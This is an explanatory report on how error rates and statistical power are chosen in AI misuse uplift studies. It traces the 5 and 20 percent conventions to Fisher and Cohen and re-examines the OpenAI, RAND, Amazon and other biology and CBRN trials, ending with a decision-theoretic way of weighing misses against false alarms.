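# Choosing error rates for AI misuse studies when a missed danger could be catastrophic

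## What do the 5 percent and 20 percent error rates mean, and where do they come from?

An uplift study is an experiment that assigns people to work with or without an AI model and compares how well they do. Uplift is how much better people perform with the model than with only other tools, such as the internet. Researchers run these studies on many kinds of work, from teaching to programming, but this report is about misuse studies, which test whether a model would help people with little training carry out a dangerous task, most often in biology. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners for the research organization RAND, reports that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about AI. For instance, a developer whose study finds no uplift has an argument for releasing a model with lighter safeguards.

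A misuse study can raise a false alarm by reporting uplift that does not exist, or it can miss uplift that does exist. Most researchers plan for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of a miss. They took both figures from ordinary science, where a miss usually delays a discovery until someone else makes it, whereas a miss in a misuse study could contribute to mass casualties.

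The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that leading organizations contradict one another: the UK AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's performance from one version to the next. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, give the plainest definition: performing better than with internet resources alone. In their study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. An effect that large is hard to miss, so the choice of error rates matters most when the effect is smaller or when few people succeed at all.

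### A two-arm study and its two errors

The simplest uplift study has two groups, or arms. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, everyone worked on the same laboratory tasks without human guidance, and assessors who did not know each person's arm judged the results. The main outcome was the number of people in each arm who completed a core sequence of three tasks.

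Even if the models made no difference, the success rates in the two arms would rarely match exactly, because one arm might happen to contain a few more patient or dexterous people. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the models make no difference. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a limit that the researchers set beforehand, they reject the null hypothesis and report uplift.

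That limit is the false positive rate, or alpha: the chance that a study reports uplift when there is none. With alpha at 5 percent, one in every twenty studies of models that give no uplift would end in a false alarm. The false negative rate, or beta, is the chance that a study fails to report uplift of a stated size when it exists. Power is one minus beta, so a 20 percent chance of a miss and 80 percent power are the same thing. (Textbooks call the false alarm a Type I error and the miss a Type II error.)

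An uplift study normally tests only whether the model helps, so the natural choice is a one-sided test, in which only a gap in favor of the AI arm counts as evidence. Hong and colleagues used one. A two-sided test also checks whether the model hurts performance, which splits an overall 5 percent error rate into 2.5 percent for each direction. Rates below are one-sided unless stated otherwise.

### Power for what?

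A study's power depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. The same study has more power to detect a large effect than a small one, so a power figure is almost meaningless without an effect size.

For example, Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet arm and 40.4 percent of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. To detect that gap with 90 percent power, they needed about 75 people per arm, which they got. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 6.6 percent of the internet arm finished. From that lower baseline, they estimated that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to roughly 12 percent,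 nearly double, and tripling them would raise it to roughly 17 percent.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with the chosen power. For the same trial, a rough calculation with 80 percent power puts it near a rise from the observed baseline of 6.6 percent to 20 percent. If the true increase was smaller than about a tripling, the trial's chance of missing it was higher than the conventional 20 percent.

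Any three of sample size, alpha, effect size and power determine the fourth, as *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) explains. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the required sample size. With a two-sided alpha of 5 percent and 80 percent power, a researcher comparing two averages needs 26 people per group to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread), 64 per group to detect 0.5, and 393 per group to detect 0.2.

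Some researchers don't plan uplift studies around error rates. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats these studies as descriptive work on how people and AI systems interact, where statistical power matters less than it does in a hypothesis test. It argues that no objective calculation gives the best sample size, though larger studies are still better. That is reasonable for research into how uplift happens, but less so when someone uses the result to decide whether a model is safe to release, because that decision is yes or no and can be wrong in either direction. Some uplift studies are also very small. The comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, includes one with 8 participants and one with 10.

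### The trade-off at a fixed sample size

Once participants have finished the study, researchers can adjust only how strong the evidence must be before they report uplift, and they should choose that threshold before seeing the data. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, and a simple formula gives the increase in misses.

Imagine running the same study over and over. The gap between the arms would vary from one run to the next, and the typical size of that variation is the standard error. Let *d* be the true effect measured in standard errors, and let *z* be the cut-off, also in standard errors, above which the researchers report uplift. If the model has no effect, the observed gaps form a bell curve around zero, and 5 percent of that curve lies above 1.645. That is the cut-off for an alpha of 5 percent. If the model does have an effect, the whole curve moves up so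 that its center sits at *d*, and power is the share of the curve that now lies above the cut-off:

power = Φ(*d* − *z*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. We can check the formula against the planning figures of Hong and colleagues. With 75 people per arm and their assumed success rates, the standard error is about 7.2 percentage points, so the assumed gain of 21.6 points is about 2.98 standard errors. The formula gives Φ(2.98 − 1.645), or 91 percent, close to the 90 percent they were aiming for. The formula is approximate, and it is less accurate when only a few people succeed.

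For 80 percent power the true effect has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off. A study built to the conventional rates therefore has *d* = 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.49, for the effect its designers had in mind. Keeping the participants and the true effect as they are, and moving only the cut-off, gives these results:

| False positive rate (alpha) | Cut-off *z* | Power | False negative rate (beta) |
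|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.58 | 46% | 54% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 56% | 44% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 89% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 95% | 5% |

With the same number of participants, raising alpha from 5 to 20 percent cuts the miss rate from 20 to 5 percent. This means 15 more false alarms in every hundred studies of models that give no uplift, and 15 fewer misses in every hundred studies of models that give uplift of the stated size. Lowering alpha to 0.5 percent makes a study more likely to miss the effect than to find it, unless the researchers also make the study bigger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets this lower threshold (0.005) for novel causal claims about AI, in place of the common 0.05. Which row of the table is best depends on how bad the consequences of each error are, which the formula doesn't take into account.

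Only a better or larger study reduces both errors together. To hold both at 5 percent, *d* has to rise from 2.49 to 1.645 + 1.645, or 3.29. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so the study would need (3.29 / 2.49)², or about 1.75, times as many participants. A study with 100 people per arm would need 175. Keeping false alarms at 5 percent and cutting misses to 1 percent would take about two and a half times the original number.

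All of this assumes the effect size the designers planned for. If the real effect is half as large, *d* drops to 1.24, and power at the usual 5 percent alpha drops to 34 percent. Raising alpha to 20 percent only partly makes up for the study being too small, because power rises to 66 percent and the study would still miss about one dangerous model in three.

### Fisher's convenient limit

The 5 percent figure comes from farming research. Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, where the statistical department studied the precision of field experiments from about 1923. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) observed that chance alone produces a deviation of about two standard deviations or more, in either direction, roughly one time in twenty. He called it "convenient" to take this point as the limit for judging a deviation significant.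 Convenience was the whole argument, since two is a round number and the corresponding probability is very close to 1 in 20.

In the same passage, Fisher wrote that a researcher who followed the rule would be led to follow up a negative result only once in 22 trials. The harm he had in mind from a false alarm was therefore some wasted work on the next experiment. He also warned that small effects would escape notice if the data were too few, and that no lowering of the standard of significance would fix this. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a looser threshold catches some effects that a strict one misses. But he was nearly right about effects that are small relative to the standard error. At *d* = 0.5, raising alpha from 5 to 20 percent increases power only from 13 to 37 percent, and a fifth of harmless cases then produce false alarms.

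A year later, Fisher (1926) was more explicit in *The arrangement of field experiments* about how much of this was taste. He told readers who found 1 in 20 too lenient that they could draw the line at 2 percent or 1 percent instead (the quotation collection *on significance i*, 2024, gives the full passage). He himself preferred to set a low standard of 5 percent and ignore entirely any result that fell short of it. But he considered a scientific fact established only if a properly designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach this level, a condition that later users of the figure tended to drop. So he treated a single result at 5 percent as a reason to continue, and required repeated results for proof.

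It seems safer to say that the 5 percent threshold suited farming research, where false alarms were easy to correct, than to say that Fisher chose it for that reason. The blog post *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) quotes an argument that he deliberately chose a generous alpha to screen for promising farming methods. On this account, if someone wrongly announced that a new method improved yields, others would soon try it and fail, so the error would do less harm than overlooking a useful method. This fits the setting well, and it would mean that the original 5 percent leaned toward avoiding misses. But in the two passages Fisher writes about convenience and personal preference, and someone mainly worried about misses would be unlikely to advise ignoring every result that falls short of the threshold.

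Nor did he put a number on misses. "Rarely fails" is as close as these passages come.

### Neyman and Pearson on striking the balance

A few years later, Neyman and Pearson (1933) gave misses equal standing with false alarms in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They argued that no test based on probability can by itself provide valuable evidence that one particular hypothesis is true or false, but that a test can provide a rule of behavior. A researcher calculates a quantity from the data, rejects the hypothesis if the quantity exceeds a fixed limit, and otherwise accepts it. Someone who always follows such a rule will not be wrong too often in the long run. Their example was a rule that rejects a true hypothesis no more than once in a hundred times and also rejects false ones "sufficiently often". They attached no special importance to the 1 percent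 figure.

They then compared the two errors to an old problem of Laplace's about how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one, they wrote, depends on the consequences: whether the punishment is death or a fine, how much danger released criminals pose to the community, and current views on the ethics of punishment. Mathematics can show how to control and minimize the two risks, but how to strike the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

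The comparison applies almost unchanged to misuse studies, where a false alarm means judging a harmless model dangerous and a miss means judging a dangerous model harmless. The most important question is then how much danger a miss poses to the community, and nothing in the 1933 paper justifies fixing the error rates at 5 and 20 percent in advance.

Neyman (1957) made the point about choice even more plainly, calling the level of significance "totally at the disposal of the experimenter". He added that once the test and the level are fixed, so is the chance of a miss for each possible size of the true effect. This is why power always refers to a stated effect. It also suggests how misses came to get less attention in practice, since a researcher who sets alpha out of habit and then recruits as many people as the budget allows has set the miss rate without checking it.

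### Cohen's fallback of 80 percent

Cohen found this kind of habit when he reviewed the 1960 volume of a leading psychology journal. Its studies had an average power of 48 percent to detect a medium-sized effect. Researchers were spending months on experiments that would miss such an effect about half the time, even if it existed. Cohen responded with a handbook of power analysis, first published in 1969, in which he proposed 80 percent power as a general convention.

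Cohen gave practical reasons for choosing 80 percent power. Much lower power would make the risk of a miss too great, and much higher power would require larger samples than most investigators could collect. The choice also reflected his view of how serious each error is. He thought behavioral scientists who considered the matter would more often than not find a false claim worse than a failure to find something, and he took this to be the conventional scientific view. Alpha, the false positive rate, was already 5 percent by custom. If a false positive is about four times as serious as a miss, the tolerable miss rate is about four times 5 percent, or 20 percent.

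The 20 percent figure is based on the 5 percent figure, so anything arbitrary in the first choice carries over to the second. Cohen called his choice arbitrary but reasonable, and noted that an engineer in industrial quality control can estimate what each kind of error costs in money, while a psychologist has to weigh them by judgment. He meant the convention for investigators with no other basis for choosing, and hoped that anyone with a substantive reason to pick a different value would ignore it. A possible contribution to mass casualties is surely such a reason, so a team that defaults to 80 percent power in a misuse study is going against Cohen's advice.

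### Medical trials, and the power that studies reach

Medical research adopted both figures as a standard for planning and judging trials, but not always the reasons behind them. *Adequate statistical power in clinical trials*, an analysis of trials published after 1974, used a 5 percent threshold and counted any trial with less than 80 percent power as underpowered. It justified the 80 percent cut-off by "historical arguments" and called it standard but relatively arbitrary, then repeated the analysis at 70 and 90 percent to see whether the choice mattered. Testing other cut-offs is a sensible way to handle a convention, but it doesn't address how much a missed treatment effect would harm patients.

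Trials usually have far less than 80 percent power. *The Impact of Study Size on Meta-analyses* examined 77,237 studies in the Cochrane database, a large collection of systematic reviews of medical evidence. Median power to detect a 30 percent reduction in the risk of a bad outcome was 13 percent. In 70 percent of the meta-analyses that pooled these studies, no study had adequate power to detect an effect of that size. For a 20 percent reduction, which the paper considers more realistic in many settings, the share rose to 85 percent. These figures depend on the effect size chosen for the analysis, and some of the trials may have had adequate power for the larger effects their designers expected. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions*, which covers treatments for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, found that median power had risen somewhat over time but remained far below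 80 percent, and concluded that researchers were in effect assuming very large effects to be realistic. The underpowered trials in that analysis also reported larger effects than the adequately powered ones, which would be expected if small studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished.

Psychology, the field Cohen was writing for, did no better. His primer describes a review by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer of 54 articles from 1984. Two mentioned power, and none estimated it. In seven of the studies, the researchers had predicted no effect and took a nonsignificant result as confirmation. The median power of those tests to detect a medium-sized effect was 25 percent, so they would typically have missed an effect of that size about three times in four.

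## What have the conventional rates done in actual uplift studies?

The same problem carried over to misuse studies, and it became apparent in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) OpenAI wanted a test that would warn it if a model gave people much better access to dangerous biological information than the internet does. People with the model scored higher, but OpenAI reported that the difference was not statistically significant. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant under one simpler statistical test.

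### OpenAI's study and its footnote

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Outside specialists, who did not know which tools a person had used, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard people found it.

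With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 points higher among the students. The other three measures showed no clear difference.

To judge these gains, OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, for each of five measures on each of five tasks in both groups, or 50 tests in total. It then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests to keep the rate across all of them within that limit. No result was statistically significant after the correction. OpenAI doesn't say what number it divided by. The threshold for each result would have been 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent if it counted all 50 tests, or 0.5 percent if it counted only the ten accuracy tests.

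According to the footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that measure and so had not needed a correction. OpenAI doesn't give a p-value or specify which group this refers to, but the experts are more likely because their gain was more than three times as large.

OpenAI wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to minimize false positives, but that false negatives may be much worse in evaluations of model risk because they make the tripwire less reliable. It also read its results as a sign that the unrestricted version of GPT-4 may help experts find information. But it offered no alternative test, and its headline finding was "at most a mild uplift".

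OpenAI also wanted to keep the study small because every participant learns something about creating biological threats, a concern most scientists don't have. It acknowledged that with 100 participants the study could detect only very large effects.

### What the correction cost

There is good reason to correct for multiple tests, because each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2017) addresses the same problem in drug trials where success on any one of several outcomes would be enough to call a drug effective. An FDA podcast compares this to the weather. If today and tomorrow each have a 10 percent chance of rain, the chance of rain on at least one of the two days is close to 20 percent. With ten independent tests at 5 percent each, a harmless model would set off at least one false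 alarm 40 percent of the time. With 50 tests, it would do so 92 percent of the time, and people would soon ignore the alarms.

The price is power. When a study compares the averages of two groups of 25, the standard error of the difference is √(2/25), or 0.28 standard deviations. For 80 percent power, the true effect has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, so the minimum detectable effect is

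(*z* + 0.84) × 0.28

where *z* is the cut-off for a single test. The last column below shows how often one test would detect an effect of 0.70 standard deviations, the smallest that a single uncorrected test detects with 80 percent power.

| Number of tests | Alpha for each test | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Power to detect 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.70 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.79 | 70% |
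| 10 | 0.5% | 0.97 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 27% |

With a correction for 50 tests, a single comparison in OpenAI's study could reliably detect only effects well above 0.8 standard deviations, the size Cohen called large. To bring the detectable effect back down to 0.70, OpenAI would have needed about 63 people per arm instead of 25.

The table somewhat understates the study's overall chance of finding an effect, because the study tested for one several times. Suppose a model raises experts' accuracy by half a standard deviation on each of the five tasks, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. At least one of the five accuracy results would then be significant about 58 percent of the time with the threshold for ten tests, and about 32 percent of the time with the threshold for 50. A single test on each person's average score would detect the same effect about 85 percent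 of the time, because it needs no correction for multiple tests and averaging five tasks reduces the influence of luck on any one of them.

The chance of missing this model could be 15 percent or 68 percent depending on how the researchers divide up the question, even with the same people, the same answers and the same nominal 5 percent error rate.

### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued for the single test in an online essay. He described the Bonferroni correction as a guard against fishing expeditions, in which a scientist with no clear hypothesis tries many comparisons and reports whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to the model makes people more accurate. Marcus argued that one t-test on overall accuracy was therefore the natural analysis, and that the correction hid a result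 OpenAI should have reported as significant. He added that even if the correction had been right, a study this small could not show that there was no effect.

This seems correct on the main point. Accuracy was the first result OpenAI presented, and total accuracy is closer to what a tripwire has to detect than 50 separate comparisons are. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as scores from the same people on related tasks almost certainly do. But OpenAI's write-up doesn't name total accuracy as the main outcome chosen in advance. Someone who picks it after seeing the data is choosing among several reasonable tests, which is a mild form of the fishing the correction is meant to prevent. Correcting for two tests, one per group, would have addressed most of that worry, and the table shows that it would have reduced power much less.

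Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and among the experts the group with GPT-4 did better on all five. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which happens one time in 32, and called the result significant even by that crude measure. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If random assignment put a few more capable biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the GPT-4 group would lead on all five by luck about one time in ten, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one time in six. OpenAI ran a better test, which added up each person's high scores across the five tasks and compared the totals. The difference was not significant, although OpenAI described the effects as moderately large.

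He also pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and wrote that experts could be seen as four times more likely to succeed with GPT-4. He chose this comparison from ten possible ones after seeing the results. Even on its own, it is weak evidence, because if five people succeed in total, at least four of them will be in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time by chance alone.

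Marcus wanted the next study to have a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test (meaning researchers publish the plan for it before collecting the data), with no Bonferroni correction. That is good advice, but a single uncorrected test doesn't help much if the study is too small.

### RAND's fifteen teams

In the same month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND exercise in which 15 teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans. The main comparison used 12 of the teams, four with only the internet and eight that also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, and eight experts scored the plans on a 9-point scale. The teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the 3.52 average of the teams without one. The difference was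 far from significant (p = 0.64).

Mouton and colleagues estimated that 12 teams could reveal a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The first estimate is optimistic. Their published results imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, and with so few teams an observed difference has to reach 1.0 to be significant at 5 percent in a two-sided test. If the true effect were exactly 1.0, the study would miss significance about half the time. For 80 percent power, the true effect would have to be around 1.4 points, or 40 percent of the average internet-only score.

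The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have been a real improvement in plans that averaged 3.5.

Much of the noise came from who was on each team. The other three teams had different backgrounds. One, whose members were experienced with language models but not with biology, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Its members mostly relied on reading the academic literature well, and their plan did not go through a round of discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or of language models came lowest and third lowest, despite having a model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team probably mattered more than access to a model. When teams differ that much, a study needs many more of them to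 measure what the model adds.

RAND based its conclusion on the chat logs as well as the p-value. The researchers found nothing in the logs that gave the teams a meaningful advantage over the internet, and they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The public message was less careful. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the conclusion that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and called this a possible overstatement. The exercise had tested only planning. Walsh made a similar complaint about OpenAI's headline and thought neither study should count as definitive.

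### One uncorrected test with 153 people

Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial in 2025 that came close to what Marcus had asked for, although it recruited novices instead of experts. It tested one preregistered main outcome once, with no correction. The models' safety filters were off, and the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory.

Four people in the AI arm (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet arm (6.6 percent). The p-value was 0.76. Given five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, said in its summary that with so few successes, "one or two lucky participants" could swing the outcome.

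This happened despite careful planning. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent in the internet arm and 27 percent in the AI arm, lower than the researchers had planned for. The trial could probably have detected even that gap. A rough calculation gives about 77 percent power with the test the researchers first planned, and about 70 percent with the more conservative one they adopted when successes turned out to be rare. Power to detect a rise from 12 to 20 percent would have been only 30 to 40 percent.

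Even the forecasters' estimate of 12 percent for the internet arm was nearly double the actual success rate, so the trial had far less power than planned. A study's miss rate therefore depends partly on how many people succeed without the model, which nobody knows until the study is over.

The results for individual tasks were more informative. The AI arm did better on four of the five, and on the most favorable task 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent in the internet arm, with a p-value of 0.059. That difference is not significant at the conventional 5 percent threshold, but at 10 percent it would have counted as uplift on that task. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the same comparison was significant, with a p-value of 0.025. Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for testing four tasks separately, because each one measured a distinct skill and they thought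 a correction would be too conservative. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would have lowered the threshold to 1.25 percent, and the result among frequent attendees would not have been significant either. OpenAI had faced a similar choice and had applied a correction.

The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. As with Marcus's coins, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured the same people at every step, and anyone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones.

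Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any improvement was about 85 percent. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than a planned one. The upper end of the interval helps show how large an uplift the trial can rule out, which is a separate question from whether it found any.

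If the true effect on the core sequence were about 1.4-fold, it would raise completion from 6.6 percent to just over 9 percent. The trial's main test would have detected an effect of that size only about one time in ten. The researchers would have needed roughly 1,200 people in each arm for 80 percent power. Even with alpha raised to 20 percent, the trial would have been more likely to miss the effect than to find it.

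### Amazon's joint requirements

In July 2026, Amazon published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The paper describes a decision rule that combines several conditions and applies it in a study of 527 people without expert knowledge. Participants wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with three groups of about 45 people for each type. The first group used only the internet, then revised their plans with the model on a second day. The second used only the internet and had no second day. The third had the model from the start.

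This allowed Amazon to compare plans written from scratch with the model against plans written without it, and revised plans against the same people's first versions. Experts scored the plans on many metrics, such as technical accuracy and the chance of success. Amazon counted the uplift as material if at least one metric showed, in both comparisons, a gain that was significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10 percent of the metric's scale.

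Only the radiological area met the rule. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help it had given and updated its content filters. In repeat tests, the model was below the thresholds. So the rule can raise an alarm, but how often it would miss a dangerous model is harder to say because Amazon reports no power calculation.

Requiring both comparisons to succeed makes misses more likely. If each of two independent tests has 80 percent power, both succeed 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the time, and the miss rate rises from 20 to 36 percent. Amazon's two comparisons are not fully independent because both use the first group's original plans. If those plans happened to be poor, both comparisons would favor the model, so joint power would be somewhat above 64 percent. Two independent tests would each need about 89 percent power to reach 80 percent jointly, which takes roughly a third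 more participants.

The 10 percent condition applies to the observed gain, not the true one. If the true gain is exactly 10 percent of the scale, the observed gain will fall below 10 percent by chance about half the time, however many people the study recruits. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which is 9.8 percent of its range, so that result would have failed Amazon's rule whatever its p-value.

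The number of metrics, by contrast, makes the rule more likely to catch a model that helps a little with everything. The experts scored each step of a plan on five metrics and the whole plan on four more, so a plan with five scored steps has 29 metrics, any one of which could trigger the rule. The correction for multiple tests removes part of this advantage. In the biological area, 49 people planned with the model from the start and 90 planned without it. A single one-sided test on those groups could detect an effect of about 0.44 standard deviations with 80 percent power, but correcting for 29 tests raises that to about 0.67. Whether the whole rule is more or less sensitive than a single test depends on how strongly the metrics are correlated. Amazon could have checked this before the study by simulating data with a known effect.

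The effect on false alarms is much clearer. A model that helps with neither kind of planning would trigger the rule only if it passed the corrected threshold twice on the same metric. If the two comparisons were independent, that would happen in any one area in fewer than one study in 10,000. The shared plans make it more likely, but the real false positive rate is still far below the rule's stated 5 percent.

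Amazon required uplift in both writing and revising plans, to be confident that any uplift it found was substantive and not noise. This guards against false alarms, but it fits a misuse study poorly because an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that made people much better at writing a plan from scratch but no better at revising one would pass. Something similar happened in the chemical area, where the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans but did not help enough with new ones, and Amazon recorded no material uplift. Amazon also found that the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions in at least one area, so it is odd to treat one as confirmation of the other.

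### When the effect is large

The choice of error rates hardly mattered in Zhang and colleagues' study, which tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models over two months. The other 47 had scientific and programming experience, and each typically did one longer task, either with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

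Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On a logarithmic scale, this effect is almost six standard errors from zero, well above the usual cut-off of 1.645 and even the 3.09 required after a correction for 50 tests. If the true effect is equally large, a repeat of the study would almost always detect it under either cut-off.

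People with AI models did better than people without them on seven of the eight problem sets. On the eighth, they scored slightly lower (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for the models to add.

The trial by Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation. On the computer-based problems, 57 people were enough to show clear uplift under almost any error rate, but the laboratory results from 153 people did not settle whether there was any.

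## How can a missed danger be weighed against a false alarm?

When a study's result depends on its error rates, as OpenAI's did, someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. Using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, researchers can assign a number to the harm from each kind of mistake and choose the rule with the lowest expected harm. The best error rates then depend on how bad each mistake would be and how likely the model is to be dangerous, and they can be far from 5 and 20 percent.

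### The expected loss

Suppose a developer has a new model that is dangerous with probability *p*. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose also that a dangerous model gives a fixed, stated amount of uplift and a harmless model gives none. The developer runs an uplift study and then decides whether to add safeguards. Adding them to a harmless model is a false alarm, which costs money and makes the model less useful for no benefit. Leaving them off a dangerous model is a miss. The loss from a miss is the harm the safeguards would have prevented, minus the expense and reduced usefulness they would have caused. The two correct decisions count as zero loss.

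A false alarm therefore has probability (1 − *p*) × alpha, and a miss has probability *p* × beta. Multiplying each probability by its cost gives

expected loss = (1 − *p*) × alpha × cost of a false alarm + *p* × beta × cost of a miss

Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, uses the same formula for a factory that has to decide which of its devices are faulty.

In an invented example, the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, and a miss causes a loss of 90. A study with the conventional error rates of 5 percent for false alarms and 20 percent for misses then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 1, or 0.045, from false alarms and 0.1 × 0.20 × 90, or 1.8, from misses. Misses account for nearly all of the expected loss, even though the convention controls them less strictly than false alarms.

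### The best cut-off

A developer can minimize overall expected loss by choosing, for each possible result, the decision that contributes less to it. Adding safeguards after a given result contributes the probability that a harmless model would produce that result, times (1 − *p*), times the loss from a false alarm, where *p* is the probability, before seeing the result, that the model is dangerous. Leaving safeguards off contributes the probability that a dangerous model would produce the result, times *p*, times the loss from a miss.

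The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. Rearranging the comparison, the developer should add safeguards when the likelihood ratio is greater than

*K* = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm ÷ (*p* × cost of a miss)

In the example, the cost ratio *K* is 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 90), or 0.1, so the developer should add safeguards after any result that is more than a tenth as probable when the danger is real as when it is not. *K* isn't always low when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. It would be exactly 1 if the chance of danger were 1 percent and a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives this threshold as a classical result and applies it to a regulator whose applicants each have a different chance of deserving approval.

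For the bell curves used earlier, where *d* is the true effect in standard errors, an observed gap of *x* standard errors has a likelihood ratio of exp(*dx* − *d*²/2). Setting that equal to *K* gives the cut-off:

*z* = *d*/2 + ln(*K*)/*d*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The term *d*/2 is the point halfway between the two curves, where a result is equally probable under both. The other term moves the cut-off down when misses matter more and up when false alarms do. With *d* = 2.49, the value for a study built to the conventional rates, the best error rates are these:

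| Cost ratio *K* | Cut-off *z* | False positive rate (alpha) | False negative rate (beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.80 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 2.7 | 1.64 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.24 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 38% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | −0.61 | 73% | 0.1% |

The conventional pair is best only when *K* is near 2.7, where the expected loss from false alarms is well above the expected loss from misses. At the other end of the table, the expected loss from misses is a hundred times larger than that from false alarms, and the cut-off is negative. The developer would then add safeguards even if people with the model did slightly worse than people without it, because that result is too weak as evidence to outweigh the hundredfold difference. A tie between the two arms has a likelihood ratio of about 0.045, so the developer would also add safeguards after a tie if *K* were below that.

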